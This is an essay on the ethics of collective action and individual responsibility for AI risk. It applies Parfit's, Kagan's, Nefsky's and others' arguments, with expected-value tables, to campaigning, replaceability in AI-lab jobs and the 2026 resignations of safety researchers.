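Parfit rejected the idea of avoiding this problem by dividing the total effect among the people who produced it. Suppose five people are about to save 25 lives in a rescue that needs only four of them, so each person's share is five lives. One of them could leave and save somebody else. If he compared shares, he would stay, since five is more than one. But the other four can save all 25 without him, so if he leaves, 26 people live rather than 25.

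Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes a dispute about this. Frank Jackson denies that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, make a mistake if they look only at the effects of each act. Eggleston sides with Parfit, but thinks Parfit has let mere participation matter, which was Parfit's own complaint about dividing the total into shares. Eggleston's point seems fair. Someone deciding whether to act also needs to know whether a group will do more good if she joins it, so it is not very helpful for her to know only that the group does good.

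### The chance of being pivotal

Kagan answers that in many of these cases most acts make no difference, but a few make a large one. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken usually has no effect on how many chickens farms raise. But if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, her purchase was pivotal, because without it the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer. If she knows nothing about the day's sales, her chance of being pivotal is 1 in 25. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken raised and killed. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because with a larger crate she is less likely to be pivotal but affects proportionately more chickens if she is.

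Her place in the queue doesn't matter either. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, all of them are pivotal, because the total would have been 24 if any one of them had not bought one. If 67 people buy one, nobody is pivotal, including the fiftieth customer, because the butcher would still have ordered two crates for 66 buyers.

The same reasoning works for a single threshold. Suppose N people could each join an effort that will prevent a harm if at least T of them join, and T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N. If k others join, one more person makes the difference only if T is k + 1. Her chance of making the difference is therefore 1/N, however many others join. If success would save V lives, her expected effect is V/N lives. With 10,000 people and 10,000 lives at stake, she has a one in 10,000 chance of saving 10,000 lives, which is one expected life. Dividing the total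 into equal shares gives the same figure, but here it measures the expected effect of her joining.

Kagan accepts that the argument depends on what the customer knows. If she had proof that the shop would sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, she would know that her purchase made no difference to any chicken. A consequentialist could then object to the purchase only on other grounds, such as the example she set.

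Kagan thinks the torture machine must also have triggers. Suppose that after each switch is flipped, someone asks the victim whether he is in pain. He says no when no switches are flipped and yes when a thousand are, so his answer must change somewhere in between, and the switch that changes it makes a difference he can feel. Asker (2023) reports in *The problem of collective impact* that Nefsky is not convinced and thinks some collective harms may have no sharp thresholds. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, also denies that every collective problem involves triggers, and argues that expected value can't settle some of the problems that do, because they involve infinities. The dispute about sharp thresholds may not often matter for AI, since it is usually definite whether a company has released a system or a legislature has passed a bill.

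### When the threshold is far away

A more practical objection is that people often know enough to tell that they are nowhere near a threshold. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, so whoever bought the 18,001st shirt would cause 5,000 more to be printed. For the expected effect of buying a shirt to be one extra shirt, a customer would need a one in 5,000 chance of buying that 18,001st shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales can see that the chance is far lower.

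Suppose 10,000 other people will decide independently whether to join an effort that would save 10,000 lives if enough people joined, and each has a 50% chance of joining. About 5,000 will join, and the number will usually be within 100 of that. One more person would make the effort succeed if the number of others who join is exactly one short of the number needed.

| Number of others needed for her to be pivotal | Chance that exactly this many join | Expected lives saved if she joins |
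|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 125 | 80 |
| 5,100 | 1 in 930 | 11 |
| 5,200 | 1 in 370,000 | 0.03 |
| 5,500 | about 1 in 7 × 10²³ | effectively none |

The simple 1/N argument would put the value of joining at roughly one life in every row. The true value is higher when the threshold is within about 150 of the expected turnout, and much lower when it is further away. If the threshold is only a tenth above the expected turnout, joining does almost no good.

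The table is for a case in which she knows that each person's chance of joining is exactly 50%, and people rarely know anything so precise. Suppose instead that she thinks every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Then every turnout from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely, and her chance of being pivotal is 1 in 10,001 wherever the threshold lies. So Kagan's figure is about right for someone who knows almost nothing about the situation, and Budolfson's conclusion is right for someone who knows a lot, but most people thinking of joining a campaign are somewhere in between.

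Budolfson thinks that we know a lot in real markets, because there is reliably some slack between the customer and the producer. Shops throw away unsold meat, and ranchers whose costs rise may feed their cattle less. If someone turns off the lights at home, the change in her meter reading disappears when the power company adds up its figures. He argues that these buffers needn't be large, as long as people can rely on them.

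But a buffer stops a purchase from affecting production only if the producer doesn't adjust output to sales. Suppose Richard printed 5,000 more shirts each month than his average monthly sales over the past year. One extra sale would raise that average by a twelfth of a shirt for each of the next twelve months, so he would print one more shirt in all. If he rounded to the nearest box, an extra sale would have a small chance of making him print a whole extra box. He would have as many spare shirts as before, but they would no longer stop a sale from affecting production. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, think other philosophers have successfully answered Budolfson. But Budolfson at least seems right that one person's effect depends on how the particular system responds, and that nobody can work it out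 from the number of participants alone.

This makes the 1/N figure a poor guide to influencing AI companies. If a company has already sold its new system to large customers and expects some public criticism, one more complaint will almost certainly change nothing. But a letter could matter much more than average if a committee is evenly divided over a safety bill and one member is reading letters from constituents.

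### Helping without making the difference

Julia Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to assume that an act can help only if it makes a difference. In a short account of her work, Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress towards an outcome from those that are superfluous. Asker states her view more exactly. An act of a certain type could help to bring about an outcome if, at the time of acting, two things are true:

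1. The outcome might fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in that way.
2. The outcome might occur, at least partly because enough people do.

If nobody yet knows whether enough people will fill the cart, a pint of water meets both conditions. Asker contrasts this with passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. The ship has infallible pumps that will start just before it is too late. If the passengers bail fast enough, each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat, but no bucketful helps, because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway.

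Nefsky also argues against philosophers who think people should contribute for reasons unrelated to influencing the outcome, such as taking part in a good project or expressing concern. In one example, three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One walker has a $5 note, another has a $10 note and the third has only a quarter. The quarter can't buy any more food, whatever the others put in, and it is hard to believe that the third walker has a strong reason to insert it just to take part. Similarly, if the point of giving a pint to the men in the desert were only to show concern, people could show it by holding up a banner and keep the water.

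Nefsky is persuasive that these reasons usually depend on the act being of some use, but it is less clear that helping, in her sense, is enough. Nye and colleagues describe a worker who can help to unionise either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers, and three other people will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance. If the bill passes, they will succeed without her. If it doesn't, she will be the only organiser and will fail. The night shift needs four organisers, and she has a 50% chance of persuading three colleagues to join her. Whichever shift she joins has a 50% chance of forming a union, and both of Nefsky's conditions hold for each. But she can make a difference only on the night shift, so she should clearly go there.

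Nye and colleagues conclude from cases like this that, other things being equal, the strength of a person's reason to contribute is proportional to the expected benefits of contributing. They think a theory based on fairness, virtue or helping can accept this too. Asker criticises Nefsky on different grounds and argues that Nefsky's account fails the standards it sets for other theories. One of these standards is that the reason to contribute should be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience to the person.

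Nefsky may still be right that an act can help without making a difference. A person who cast one of a million votes for the winning side can reasonably say that she helped. But helping in this sense is a poor guide to what to do next, because a person could help hundreds of efforts to make AI safer in this way and has time for only a few. It is much better to choose the efforts where one more person is likely to change the result.

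### Duties to organise

One person often cannot change the result unless others agree to act with her. Freeing the child trapped under the boat, for instance, takes twenty people. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins argues that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group is a moral agent only if it has enough structure. The crowd on the bank lacks that structure, so it has no duty to lift the boat. If duties require ability, no individual in the crowd has that duty either. But each of them may have what Collins calls a collectivisation duty, a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to lift the boat.

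Virginia Held, by contrast, thought that an unorganised crowd could be responsible for failing to organise. Collins's view makes it clearer who has to do what. It also avoids a difficulty that Kagan raises for group duties. A person is only a member of the group, and it is unclear how the group's duties should affect her decisions or what she should do when they conflict with her own. Some of that difficulty returns once the group has formed. Lawford-Smith (2012) argues in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* that there are four general kinds of collective obligation, which pass to the members in different ways.

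Collins (2019) adds that individuals have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate with others. Invented figures show how much signals could matter at the boat. If each of the other nineteen people has an independent 90% chance of coming to help, the chance that all of them come is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. If shouting that they are coming raises each person's chance to 99%, the chance that all nineteen come is about 83%. A signal is useful only if people believe it, and Brian Carey asks what should count as a credible commitment in an abstract published by University College Dublin. A joint open letter by AI company employees is a signal of this kind, and is probably more credible if signing it carries some risk.

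Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, considers harms that arise when many people's uncoordinated acts combine, such as climate change and gentrification. Kahn thinks governments are usually best at preventing these harms because they can share the costs more fairly, get more people to comply, and settle who must do what when several arrangements would work. Where governments have failed to act, Kahn argues that individuals have a duty to work towards institutions that will prevent the harm reliably. Kahn's duty falls on people who are contributing to the harm, whereas Collins's collectivisation duties can fall on anyone able to help.

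Institutions take time to build, so Kahn adds a duty of restraint for imminent harms. In one example, 20 people release a chemical into a lake, 30 release a second and 40 release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three gives off a gas that kills six people. Only the 20 have to hold back on Parfit's view, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. A principle based on Nefsky's view would require all 90 to hold back. Kahn prefers this, partly because it seems unfair to single out the 20 and partly because some people always ignore their duties. Suppose each person has an independent 95% chance of complying. If only the 20 have to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 36%. If all 90 have to, there is a 56% chance that at least one group complies fully, which is enough to stop the gas from forming. That still leaves a 44% chance that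 six people die, which supports Kahn's preference for an authority that can enforce a rule.

Someone worried about AI could act on a duty to organise by joining a professional body, a union or a campaign for regulation. She needn't start a new group, and if an existing one is short of members, founding a rival may leave both too small to achieve anything.

### What 10,000 people might achieve

The following example applies these methods to AI risk, using illustrative figures. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and 10,000 people working to reduce the risk together lower its probability by one percentage point. They save 80 million lives in expectation, an average of 8,000 each. Each person lowers the probability by only one in a million on average, and so will almost certainly save nobody. Saving 8,000 lives in expectation would still be an extraordinary achievement for one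 person.

But 8,000 expected lives is only one person's equal share of the total, and Parfit's example of the five rescuers shows how misleading equal shares can be. Someone deciding whether to become the 10,000th person needs to know how much she would add to what the other 9,999 will achieve. That depends on how the reduction in risk grows as more people join. In each row of this table, 10,000 people save 80 million expected lives between them.

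| How the reduction in risk grows | Expected lives saved by the 10,000th person |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of people | 8,000 |
| In proportion to its square root | about 4,000 |
| In proportion to the logarithm of one plus the number | about 870 |
| Not at all after the first 9,000 people | 0 |

The lower rows are more realistic if the first people to join a field take the most useful work. The marginal effect could also be higher than the average if a field needs a certain number of people before it can achieve much, as with the twentieth person at the boat.

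These figures assume that everyone's efforts help, but people who try to reduce AI risk can also increase it. A researcher might make systems more reliable and so lead companies to use them for more dangerous tasks. A campaign might persuade the most careful company to slow down while less careful ones overtake it. Suppose an act would save 8,000 expected lives if it worked but has a 45% chance of backfiring and causing 8,000 expected deaths instead. Its expected effect is (0.55 × 8,000) − (0.45 × 8,000), or 800 lives saved. If the same odds apply to all 10,000 people, together they lower the risk by an expected 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. If the marginal effect of one more person would otherwise be 870 lives, the same odds reduce it to about 87.

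If the 45% chance of backfiring were reliable, saving 800 expected lives would still be an excellent reason to act. But at 50% the expected effect is zero, and at 55% the act causes 800 expected deaths. It is hard to believe that anyone can estimate, to within five percentage points, the chance that an AI policy will backfire. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 40% and 60% doesn't know whether to support or oppose the policy.

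She may have a much better reason to investigate before acting. If she could learn for certain whether the act would backfire, she would do it only when it would work, and her expected effect would rise from 800 lives to 0.55 × 8,000, or 4,400. She can't be certain, but even an imperfect investigation could be worth more than acting at once, as long as it ends while she can still act.

It also matters whether people's mistakes are independent. If 10,000 people work on unrelated projects, the successes will almost certainly outnumber the failures. If they all rely on the same theory, there is a 45% chance that it is wrong and they together raise the risk by one percentage point. The expected effect is the same in both cases, but anyone who particularly wants to avoid making things worse should prefer a variety of projects.

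Published calculations of this kind can reach much larger numbers by counting future people. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of the number of human lives that could still be lived on Earth. On that estimate, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. David Thorstad has objected that such calculations often treat lowering the risk in the near future as if it lowered the risk for all time. He also thinks they tend to leave out later dangers that could end humanity anyway, and to assume too large a future population. The example with 8 billion lives avoids these objections because it counts only people alive now, but anyone who used it to argue for a duty would still have to justify the figure of one percentage point.

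### Tiny chances of vast harms

People often take precautions against risks smaller than one in a million. Most drivers put on a seat belt for a short journey on which their chance of dying is well below that, and they would be foolish not to. Some people will think that a one in a million reduction in risk is too small to create a duty, however many lives are at stake, but the seat belt example counts against this view.

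Parfit argued that small chances matter when the stakes are high or when people face them many times. He gave the example of engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a nuclear reactor component will fail disastrously on a given day. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 such components. Over ten days, there are a million chances of failure, and the probability of at least one disaster is about 63%. Likewise, if each of the 10,000 people working on AI risk ignores a one-in-a-million effect, together they ignore an effect of one percentage point.

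The case for ignoring tiny probabilities is that expected value can otherwise justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger asks for £5 and says he will use magic to kill a trillion people if he doesn't get it. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion, paying him saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If his victim thinks the chance is lower, he can threaten to kill more people. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", and nearly everyone agrees there is no duty to pay.

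In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) uses "discounting" to mean ignoring sufficiently improbable possibilities, and notes that it solves many stubborn problems. For example, some people believe it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. Almost anything they do has some tiny chance of killing one, so unless they can ignore very small chances, they could hardly do anything.

Any precise cut-off for ignoring small risks looks arbitrary. A person could also avoid a duty by dividing one large risk into many small ones, as the engineers do when they consider each component separately. The natural remedy is to add up related risks before deciding what to ignore, but it is hard to say which risks are related.

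Another reply to the stranger is that his victim has no evidence about which choice is safer, since he might just as easily kill a trillion people because she paid him. This seems a good reason not to pay, and it doesn't require her to ignore small probabilities in general. But it doesn't help when the probabilities are known. Suppose she can either save 1,000 people for certain or enter a fair lottery with a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10²⁴ lives. The lottery saves 10,000 lives in expectation, but it seems wrong to let 1,000 people die for a chance that small. A defender of expected value has to accept that she should enter the lottery or find some other reason to reject it.

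AI risk differs from both cases because the catastrophe need not be improbable. Suppose its chance is 10%, and one person's work lowers this to 9.9999%. Someone who ignores only improbable outcomes can't ignore the catastrophe, and has no obvious reason to ignore the reduction. But anyone who ignores improbable differences would have to give that person's work no weight, even though 10,000 people each making the same difference would lower the risk by a full percentage point. Ignoring only improbable outcomes is enough to deal with the stranger, and it seems much easier to defend.

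A small chance can therefore give someone a reason to act, though whether it gives her a duty depends on what she would have to give up and how good her evidence is. Suppose an hour spent on a campaign lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in a trillion. That saves 0.008 lives in expectation, or one life per 125 hours. If she could trust the figure and had nothing important to do with the hour, Singer's moderate principle might well require her to spend it on the campaign. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and a slight tendency to backfire would make it negative. She would do better to ask questions she may be able to answer, such as whether the bill is close to passing, whether people who understand AI systems think it would help, and whether the campaign is short of volunteers.

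## Causing a harm and failing to prevent it

Someone who campaigns for AI regulation is trying to prevent a harm that other people might cause. An engineer who makes AI systems more capable may be helping to cause it, and inability is much less likely to excuse her, because she could stop doing that work.

When people say they can't stop contributing to a harm, they usually mean that stopping would be a heavy burden. The engineer may have a mortgage, or a visa that depends on her employer. These burdens are real, but she is able to resign. Most people think morality can require greater sacrifices to avoid doing harm than to prevent it, so a burden that would excuse the bookkeeper from three years of retraining might not excuse the engineer from leaving a job that endangers people.

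Some people can't avoid every contribution to AI development. A pension fund may invest their savings in AI companies, or their employer may require them to use a chatbot. They therefore have no duty to avoid every contribution under "ought implies can", but they can still avoid the large ones. It can also be too late to refrain. A researcher who has published a way to make systems more capable can't take it back from everyone who has read it. She may have a duty to limit the damage, but that duty depends on what she is able to do.

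### People who aren't sure they are contributing

According to the "contribution principle", people are responsible for addressing severe deprivation insofar as they have contributed or are contributing to it. In *Applying the contribution principle*, Barry (2005) asked what people should do if they accept this but don't know whether, or how much, they have contributed to deprivation abroad. Courts handle similar uncertainty with rules about who has to prove what, how strong the proof must be and which evidence counts. Barry thinks ethics needs such rules too, but different ones, because wrongly holding someone responsible is a more serious worry in court. He argues that we should prefer to err in favour of those suffering, so even someone who merely suspects she may have contributed substantially should try to help.

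The standard of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a person contributed, F the loss from wrongly holding her responsible, and M the loss from wrongly letting her off. The expected loss is (1 − p)F if she is held responsible and pM if she is let off, so holding her responsible is better when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a court thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it should require a probability above 90%. If failing to help the victims is nine times as bad as asking for help from someone who owes none, a probability above 10% is enough.

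Many people who build or promote AI systems ought to have at least that much suspicion. A researcher who trains a leading company's models can hardly be sure she isn't adding to the danger. Without Barry's condition that the contribution be substantial, anyone who had ever paid for a chatbot would be responsible for addressing AI risk.

His argument is also harder to apply to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. People in severe poverty already need help, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe may never exist, and the research that risks causing one might also cure diseases. But a person who may be creating a danger seems to have more reason than a bystander to find out how large it is. If she concludes that she is adding to it, she can stop. Whether she can also reduce it depends on her skill and position, so ability still matters under the contribution principle.

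### A designer who decided it was his problem

Andy Matuschak, who designs experimental software interfaces, described in rough notes how his view of his own responsibility changed when he began to have ideas for using AI (*What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, 2023). He had read about AI risk for years out of mild interest, but it had never seemed a good match for his abilities and he had never had a useful idea about it. He had therefore thought of it as "someone else's problem", much like preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

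Then language models became good enough that he started thinking of interesting things to build with them. He wondered whether designing such systems, or even talking publicly about their potential, would make the problem worse, and if so, whether by enough to give him a duty to stop. He expected these models to be everywhere soon, so he thought that having no part in them might mean more or less giving up his career.

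Matuschak (2023) didn't train models himself, and the project he had in mind was only a new interface for reading. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, he reported that someone had told him "you're just not that important", because AI was moving so fast that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. He thought this was basically right about his direct effect. But his indirect effects made the harm larger than it had first seemed. Young designers looked up to him, and some might move into AI because of his work. Other people copied his designs, which attracted investors who didn't share his scruples.

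He decided not to give up AI completely. He would publish AI-based systems only if he thought they were likely to bring significant social benefit, and would avoid hype. He also ruled out systems that were likely to put people directly out of work, could be turned into weapons or might cause disastrous accidents. He could do all of this regardless of what anyone else did.

He was much more cautious about a duty to help. He wrote that he was wary of any ethics that creates strong obligations to act, since he could be doing many other worthwhile things. But he admitted that he couldn't expect good ideas about reducing the danger to come to him without effort, and he began to spend more time reading and talking about it.

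This is a reasonable position for someone who thinks duties not to cause harm are stricter than duties to prevent it. It doesn't fully justify his earlier attitude, though, since he could have given money to people who did have good ideas.

People can also suffer because someone refrained from acting. Matuschak decided not to work on self-driving cars until drivers who would lose their jobs had more protection, although he knew how many people die in road accidents and accepted that he would delay any benefits of his work. If his work would have brought safer cars sooner, some people might die because he avoided contributing to unemployment. To justify that, the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it has to be very important. The distinction seems more convincing when the harm avoided is as serious as the harm left unprevented.

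### "If I leave, someone else will do the work"

Many people in AI companies could accept that their industry is dangerous and still deny that they should leave it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm a person does by taking a job is the difference between what happens if she takes it and what would happen if she didn't.
2. If she didn't take it, someone else would do the same work equally well.
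3. So the same harm would happen either way, and taking the job does no harm.
4. A job is wrong because of a harm only if taking it makes that harm worse or more likely.
5. So this job is not wrong because of the harm.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours helped popularise this kind of reasoning, and later regretted presenting it so simply. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is typically close to zero, and for using this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The weak point is the assumption that someone equally good would take the job instead. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and its first choice will probably do the job better than a replacement would.

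Suppose a researcher's work would bring forward the release of a dangerous system by ten weeks. If she leaves, there is a 20% chance that her post stays empty and an 80% chance that the company hires someone who would bring the release forward by nine weeks. The expected speedup without her is 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 weeks, so her staying brings the release forward by an expected 2.8 weeks. That is much less than ten weeks, but if the total harm is large, the part that depends on her can still be large.

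Some employers hire as many qualified people as they can find. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm. Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take anyone else's place, and the firm gets smaller when someone leaves because nobody replaces them. Much the same is true of an AI company's research staff if the company is always short of good researchers.

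The effects also spread to other employers. If the replacement comes from a rival AI company, the rival has to fill a post too, and its research may slow down a little. If the replacement would otherwise have worked on safety, the first researcher's departure may do more harm than good. Such a chain is hard to trace very far. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

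The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker for the people whose work matters most, because their skills make them harder to replace. A company that offers a researcher an enormous salary to stay presumably doesn't think it could easily replace her. Ordinary judgements of responsibility may follow the same pattern. The psychology paper *If not me, then who?* presents a model predicting that people will hold someone more responsible for an outcome the harder that person would have been to replace.

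The argument also applies to good work. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a doctor who saves ten lives a week for a charity. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, hiring Sophie saves only one more life a week. An AI researcher who says that someone else would do the dangerous part of her job therefore has to explain why nobody else would do the useful part. She may have a good explanation, for example that the other candidates are equally good engineers but care less about safety. But it has to be true of the people who would replace her, and she has an obvious motive to believe it.

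Even a replacement who did the job equally well might not have the same influence on others. A well-known person who takes a job makes it look respectable, and one who refuses it or resigns may lead others to reconsider. In a thesis on ethical careers, Todd (2012) considered these signalling effects but argued that the work's own consequences often outweigh them. That may be true of most jobs, but some resignations have had a very large audience.

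When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, though they think calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to it. Nobody could have replaced Coxon in that role, but most resignations get little public attention, so it would be a mistake for every engineer to expect the same response.

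### Taking part when it changes nothing

Even if a replacement would do exactly the same work, the argument still depends on its fourth step, that a job isn't wrong because of a harm unless it makes the harm worse or more likely. 80,000 Hours gives the counterexample of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim just before he does.

MacAskill replies with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Gunmen are about to kill twenty people, but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim kills one himself. That person would die anyway, so Jim would make nobody worse off and would save nineteen. Even Williams, who used the case to criticise utilitarianism, thought that Jim should probably do it, but he objected to the idea that the decision is easy.

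These cases are compatible because shooting the hitman's victim helps nobody, whereas Jim saves nineteen people. So taking part in a harm that would happen anyway may be wrong unless it achieves something important. A perfectly replaceable researcher who joins an AI company only because the work is interesting and well paid is more like the person who shoots first. A researcher who joins because she can make the company's systems safer than anyone else would is more like Jim.

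MacAskill's other example of this kind is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. He used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. Nearly everyone admires him, which seems to show that working for an immoral organisation isn't always wrong. But Schindler secretly did the harmful part of his job badly. Few researchers who join an AI company to make it safer plan to do the same with their other work, and those who did would probably not keep their jobs for long.

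It also matters whether taking part changes who gets hurt. A financial trader may do no more harm than her replacement would, but she harms different people, who could complain that they would not have been harmed if someone else had taken her job. MacAskill thinks she can sometimes justify this if the harm is an unintended side effect and the benefit is much greater. He doesn't think saving 101 people would justify causing the deaths of 100 others.

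An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would have the same victims whoever built the system. So if a researcher didn't raise the chance of it, none of them could complain that she had made them worse off. In this respect the replaceability argument is stronger for AI than for finance. But if her skill raises the chance even slightly, she makes everybody's prospects worse, and the argument no longer applies.

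Some people should refuse a harmful job even if taking it would make things slightly better. Williams also described George, a chemist opposed to chemical weapons who is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. Engels seems to have acted with great integrity. An AI researcher who gives most of her salary to safety research could claim the same integrity, as long as her job doesn't add more danger than her donations remove.

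### Joining, staying and leaving

The usual case for working at a safety-minded AI company is that powerful AI is coming anyway and will be less dangerous if careful people build it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy since 2019, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) why he was joining one such company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thought the risks were serious and supported restraint in developing more capable systems, but he also thought, with some uncertainty, that the job might be the most useful thing he could do.

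Others have stayed while publicly agreeing with people who left. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's posts that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or getting systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If Hubinger and Marks are right about the danger, it would be odd to want everyone who understands it to leave.

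Coxon thought that this fear of competitors was the problem. He said that staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that employees who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable systems at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think that pushing forward was desirable.

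This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a rival's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful company's would have a 5% chance. To stay ahead, the careful company makes a series of compromises, each of which adds three percentage points to its system's risk. After four, the risk is 17%, and its employees can still truthfully say that their system is safer than the rival's. Each compromise seemed better than letting the rival win, but the fifth raises the risk to 20%, which removes the reason for wanting the careful company to win.

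A defender of the company could answer that a company that falls far behind has no influence over how anyone builds powerful AI. That is a fair point, but it supports staying near the front only if the company uses its influence to make AI safer. Employees who accept this argument should be able to say which compromises would go too far, preferably before the company makes them.

People who left other posts in 2026 gave various reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. She had believed she could help the company get ahead of the problems AI would create, but concluded that it seemed to have stopped asking the questions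 she had joined to answer. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn and argued that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants.

Hitzig's reason is the most directly relevant to ability. If she joined to influence the company and found that she couldn't, she no longer had that reason to stay. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left leading AI companies. A Chinese account of those interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), suggests that the interviewees had known about the risks from the start, and that some had joined because of them. What changed was their trust in the companies' leaders, who by some accounts listened earnestly, promised changes and then did nothing.

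This is evidence that pushing for change from inside often fails, but people who leave are more likely than others to have failed. Those who succeeded are probably still there, and may not be free to describe what they prevented. Employees also can't always choose to stay. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been pressing for outside scrutiny of its systems. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns, which the researchers dispute.

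Money makes it harder for employees to judge their own influence. MacAskill warned that people who take lucrative jobs for altruistic reasons may gradually adopt their colleagues' values, and suggested that they publicly declare their intention to give, or even bind themselves legally to do so. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see his shares lose value, but recognised that some risk to his judgement remained. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was taking shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that a system was unsafe to release. The question became more pressing after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nearly all of its 5,300 employees were then millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Wealth also makes it easier to resign, so few of them can now give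 financial need as a reason for staying.

Both sides could be right about different jobs. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he was contributing directly to what he feared, and he would have needed some large benefit to justify staying. Carlsmith's job was to improve how a model behaves, which is easier to defend. But the two kinds of work overlap. Matuschak points out that researchers invented training on human preferences partly to make models safer, and it also made them much more capable. An employee who works on safety still has to ask whether her company uses her results to reduce the danger or to release more powerful systems sooner.

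### Whether ignorance excuses

Many people who work at AI companies don't believe they are endangering anyone. A person can't deliberately avoid contributing to a harm she doesn't know about, so ignorance may excuse her where inability wouldn't. That depends largely on whether she could have known better and had reason to find out.

In a dispute on an internet forum, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable objected to people calling such employees evil. He argued that taking a job at an AI company shows less of a moral failing than taking one at a tobacco company, even if the effects of the AI job could be much worse, because most AI employees don't think their work has those effects. One critic replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud has some responsibility to help the customers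 it ruined, even if they knew nothing about the fraud.

The critic seems right about the duty to help, but this doesn't show that the employee was at fault. The customer who slips and breaks a vase may have to pay for it without being to blame. Similarly, once an innocent employee of a dangerous AI company learns of the danger, she might have a special duty to help reduce it and a duty to stop adding to it.

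The employee then conceded that many people in the industry could fairly be accused of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this might be their main moral failing. But he thought most people would fail in the same way, so it wasn't a sign of unusually bad character. His critic answered that most people don't fail in this way, since they don't work at AI companies, and that anybody who seeks that much power has to make sure they use it well.

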